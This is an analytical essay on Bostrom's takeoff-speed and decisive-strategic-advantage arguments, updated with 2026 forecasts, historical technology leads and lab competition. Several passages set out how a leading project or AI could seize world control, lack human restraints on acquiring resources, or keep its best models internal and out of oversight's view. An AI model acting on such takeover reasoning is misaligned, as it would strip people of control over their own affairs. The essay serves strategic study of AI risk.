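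Whether the takeoff has begun depends on how "human baseline" is defined. Suppose machines passed a representative adult on most desk work in 2024, match that adult at everything in late 2027, and reach strong superintelligence in mid-2028. The takeoff lasts four years if it starts with the desk work and less than a year if it starts with the last missing skill. Both are moderate on Bostrom's scale. But if the last skill arrived only days before strong superintelligence, the takeoff would count as fast under the second definition, even though people had already watched most of the progress happen.

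The crossover could also come before the human baseline, because a program could be very good at AI research without matching people at everything else. By the time it did match them, it might already be doing most of the work on its successors, and the phase in which Bostrom expected people to lead would be over.

### Forecasts after the METR report

METR's estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who has long studied AI automation, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts, and even the most aggressive gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times by November. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep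 its AI researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI.

Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods extrapolate data from Anthropic, some of it self-reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

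Paul Christiano moved further. In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), recorded after the METR report, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. This is mainly a change in dates. But if superintelligence came that soon and world output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would count as fast under his 2018 definition.

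Toby Ord is more doubtful. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, before METR's study, he says that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. He also says that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes up the different question of when it would be best for people alive today to develop superintelligence. He concludes that under many assumptions they should move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The paper does not forecast when these systems will arrive or offer a new estimate of how fast they will improve. But the strategy requires enough time for somebody to pause, and a takeoff of minutes or hours would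 leave almost no time to do so.

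## Whether the first project would gain a decisive strategic advantage

In chapter 5, Bostrom asked whether one project might get so far ahead that it could dominate the world completely, a lead he called a decisive strategic advantage. Even a takeoff of a few days would not put one group in charge of the world if several projects went through it at the same time.

Bostrom initially argued that whether the first project would gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on the speed of the takeoff. If a takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly complete its takeoff before any other project began one. If it lasted many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it in parallel, with none overwhelmingly ahead at any point. In a moderate takeoff, either could happen, depending on how far apart the projects were when it began.

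### How far ahead leaders tend to be

Followers can usually copy the leader, which keeps gaps small. Bostrom thought this might stop working once the gap was wide, because the leader's advances might depend on technology that a project far behind lacks. The leader might also be able to stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. An AI has a further advantage over a company, because its parts need not have interests of their own that would lead them to take a bribe or leave for a competitor. Bostrom acknowledged that the people running the project could still do either.

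He then looked at how long such gaps had lasted in the past. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, but knowledge spreads faster now. For six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important, he gave these approximate gaps:

| Technology | Leader | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
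| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that the leading project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The six technologies he compared all required heavy equipment, and he thought mathematical discoveries might be more similar to AI. In one such case, British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

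### Six months ahead

Bostrom's main example is a moderate takeoff lasting a year. A project needs nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before its nearest rival, so their takeoffs overlap for six months. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its competitors.

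With a lead of L months, the follower reaches the crossover in month L + 9. The leader finishes before that whenever

12 < L + 9, or L > 3

Five of the six historical gaps are longer than three months, two of them by only a month. The exception is human spaceflight.

A shorter lead might still be decisive, because a follower that has passed the crossover can remain far behind. Suppose the leader becomes a thousand times as capable in its last three months, with a rival two weeks behind. If growth is exponential, the rival is about a third as capable as the leader when the leader finishes. If growth follows the accelerating curve in Box 4, compressed into three months, the rival has less than a hundredth of the leader's capability. The value of a short lead therefore depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

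The example also assumes that the lead stays at six months. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, the 2014 reading-group post on this chapter, Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. If shared progress cut the lead to two months by the time the leader reached the crossover, the follower would reach it in month 11, before the leader finished.

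Another commenter questioned Bostrom's claim that a rival who watched the leader closely might still need many months to switch to a better approach, arguing that a rival with access to the leader's code could run it. A reply suggested that the rival might take a while to realize that its own approach was losing, or might have different computers. Neither obstacle would protect a lead for long if the rival had stolen a finished model and had enough chips to run it.

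### From advantage to singleton

A project with a decisive strategic advantage could choose not to use it. If the project did use its advantage, it might create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a world democracy, a tyranny or a dominant AI.

Bostrom's closest historical case was the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any Soviet nuclear program, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The United States could also have used the bomb to negotiate for a strong world government. It tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its monopoly if an international agency controlled nuclear technology and the great powers gave up their vetoes on nuclear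 matters. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet bloc.

Bostrom wrote only that the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage while it was the only nuclear power, and one member of the reading group doubted even that, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Destroying a few Soviet cities might have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe. If so, the United States may have held back partly because it couldn't have won without heavy losses.

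Bostrom thought several things that restrain human groups in this position might restrain an AI less. People's wants are usually bounded. Few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might value each additional resource as much as the last. People also avoid risk, settle for what is good enough, or refuse some acts on principle, and an AI need not decide in any of these ways. Revolutions often disappoint those who start them, which makes people wary of irreversible acts, but a superintelligence might foresee the results more clearly.

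Conspirators must also fear each other. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on. This gives all of them a reason to keep the existing rules. An AI that is a single agent doesn't have this problem.

The last restraint is the harm that conquest would do. Conquering the world with nuclear weapons would have killed enormous numbers of people. But a country with a large enough lead might disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily.

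These comparisons show that an AI could lack human restraints, but not how likely that is. The argument about conspirators also holds only if the AI acts as one agent. Grace noted that all the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without anyone having a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control them. When a company sells a model to thousands of customers, the copies do different jobs for people with conflicting aims.

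### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson expected machines to eventually become better than people at nearly every mental task. But in a 2014 review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he rejected a "local explosion". In this scenario, one project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds a machine that a single person with ordinary tools can usually beat, and within weeks that machine can take over the world.

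Hanson saw intelligence as just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, and a system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. Improving software is itself a wide-ranging task, so a project would need much better versions of a great many modules to be much better at it than everyone else. He thought this would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

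Feedback wouldn't solve the problem, because better software also helps people outside the project write software. If the project kept its innovations to itself, it would lose the revenue from selling them. Hanson also doubted that one great insight would make the difference. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures matter hugely.

Hanson thought that superintelligence, like industry, was not the sort of thing that one project could invent. Industry took thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places. But someone in the year 1000 who knew that it was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging it in his workshop and using it to demand obedience from his town. Hanson made an exception for brain emulation, where a sudden gain is more plausible because an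 emulation that almost works isn't very useful.

In a note added that November, Hanson objected that Bostrom gives no argument for expecting a local explosion. Bostrom mentions factors that would make one more or less likely, then assumes that readers find it likely enough to be worth planning for. The objection is too harsh about speed, since Bostrom gave that a whole chapter, but Hanson has a point about the first project's lead. Bostrom inferred that lead mainly from past technology races and said little about why rivals would lack similar feedback.

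The leading project in Bostrom's account could be large. He couldn't rule out a lone hacker, but he expected governments to nationalize any project that seemed close to a takeoff. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and a national effort on that scale would start with more than a tiny fraction of the world's resources.

Hanson still held his view five years later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that most innovation consists of many small steps. He gave the examples that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time and that the few most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. He accepted that the Go program AlphaGo was a jump, but said it was no bigger than others in the history of computing. He said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system could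 change his mind.

Language models are some evidence against him, since a single training run can make a model better at thousands of tasks at once. His estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away now also looks far too long. But he was right to expect developers to sell what they built, and no single company has yet gotten far ahead of all the others.

### A billion dollars against the world

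Paul Christiano raised a similar doubt in a guest section of the reading-group post. He wrote that new technologies normally spread and that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

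One commenter thought this requirement was too strict. Controlling a small but critical part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A project could also steal wealth faster than the world created it.

Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Theft would work only if the project were better at it than everyone else, and AI seemed to him more suited to production than to war. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it get away with robbing the world. He saw a sudden change in what is valuable as the most realistic danger. If AI research capacity abruptly became the most important resource, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to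 90%. He agreed with Bostrom that there were several reasons to expect a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved very quickly, especially if few people saw it coming.

The budgets are now much larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. In 2014, Christiano's 10,000-fold gain would have turned a billion dollars into $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output. Reaching the same share today, about $15 trillion, would take a gain of roughly 185-fold on Anthropic's revenue, and matching the world's military spending of about $3 trillion would take a 37-fold gain.

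Revenue overstates what a company can spend on research, because much of it pays for serving customers. But Anthropic has also committed $895 billion to computing, so the required gain has clearly fallen a long way since 2014. It is still large compared with Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, which was about a tenfold gain in research labor alone. The gain must also be one that competitors don't share. If OpenAI also became 185 times as productive, neither company would have gained much on the other.

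### Leads during a slower takeoff

Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this view but still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo thought that if the Germany of 1939 had fought the whole world of 1910, it would probably have won. He concluded that a thirty-year lead was enough for a decisive advantage in the industrial era, and that if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough. The leader wouldn't have to out-innovate everyone else combined, because it could use everything they published and add the discoveries it kept secret. He expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project,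 the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb.

He soon found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead if its rivals find 100 a year. If the rivals speed up tenfold, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

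If every project kept all its discoveries secret, they would all speed up together and the leader's lead in time would stay the same, as in Bostrom's example. But if only a tenth of the leader's progress came from its own work and the rest from public research, its lead would shrink dramatically. Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong, although he stood by the claim that a shorter lead would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage when progress is faster. He still thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain that advantage. Such a company might gain control of the United States government through lobbying and activism that its AI made more effective, without having to fight the country.

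### Leads in 2026

The leading AI companies' models have recently been close in capability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI released a model that matched it 23 days later, Anthropic did so after 79 days, and Meta after 141. If the gaps in Bostrom's example were this long, OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach the crossover before Google finished, but Meta would not. The index has margins of error of several points, so the exact order is uncertain.

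Google lost its lead, and by August 2026 it was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026). In November, Parekh gave those two companies' best models the same score. If feedback were already widening the leader's advantage, Google should have been harder to overtake.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, show how quickly abilities spread beyond these companies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched what the best publicly available closed model could do 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer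 lag in hacking, which Bostrom listed among the abilities most useful for taking power.

The lag hasn't clearly shrunk when measured in days. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and several major models since have been further behind. If progress is faster now than in 2024, the same number of days represents a larger difference in capability.

All these figures compare released models, and companies may have much better unreleased ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think their most capable internal models can be safely released. Some of the debate is about keeping future models for internal use only. A company that did so would be hoarding its innovations much as Kokotajlo imagined, and it would bear the cost Hanson described,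 because it couldn't sell access to its best product.

Governments are paying far more attention to AI projects than they were in 2014, when Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies didn't seem to be looking very hard for promising ones. He expected this to change once respected scientists thought superintelligence might be near. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan, as of August, to vet the most advanced models before wide release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body to test such models across the industry.

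Strategists disagree about what a leading state should do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a paper from the research organization RAND that lists whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible as one of five main uncertainties for American policy. If the United States could gain one and keep it, acting alone might make sense. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage could drive a dangerous race. They want to make the AI industry resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little.

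Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and think the threat of sabotage could deter such bids. That would work only if rivals noticed the bid in time. A project that used its best model only for its own research would be harder to watch, and a rule that applies only before a model is widely released wouldn't cover it.
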